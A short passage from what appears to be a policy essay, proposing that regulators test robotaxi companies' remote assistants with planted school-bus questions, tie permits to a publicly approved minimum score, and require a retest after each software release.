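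Green wrote about government agencies, but his demand for evidence would suit robotaxis too. A regulator could use planted questions about school buses to measure how often a company's remote assistants give the right answer, and make the company's permit depend on the result. Full public review would be harder to apply to robotaxis, because a company that releases new driving software every few weeks can't wait for a hearing before each release. The regulator could instead approve the test and the minimum score once, in public, and require the company to pass the test again after each release.
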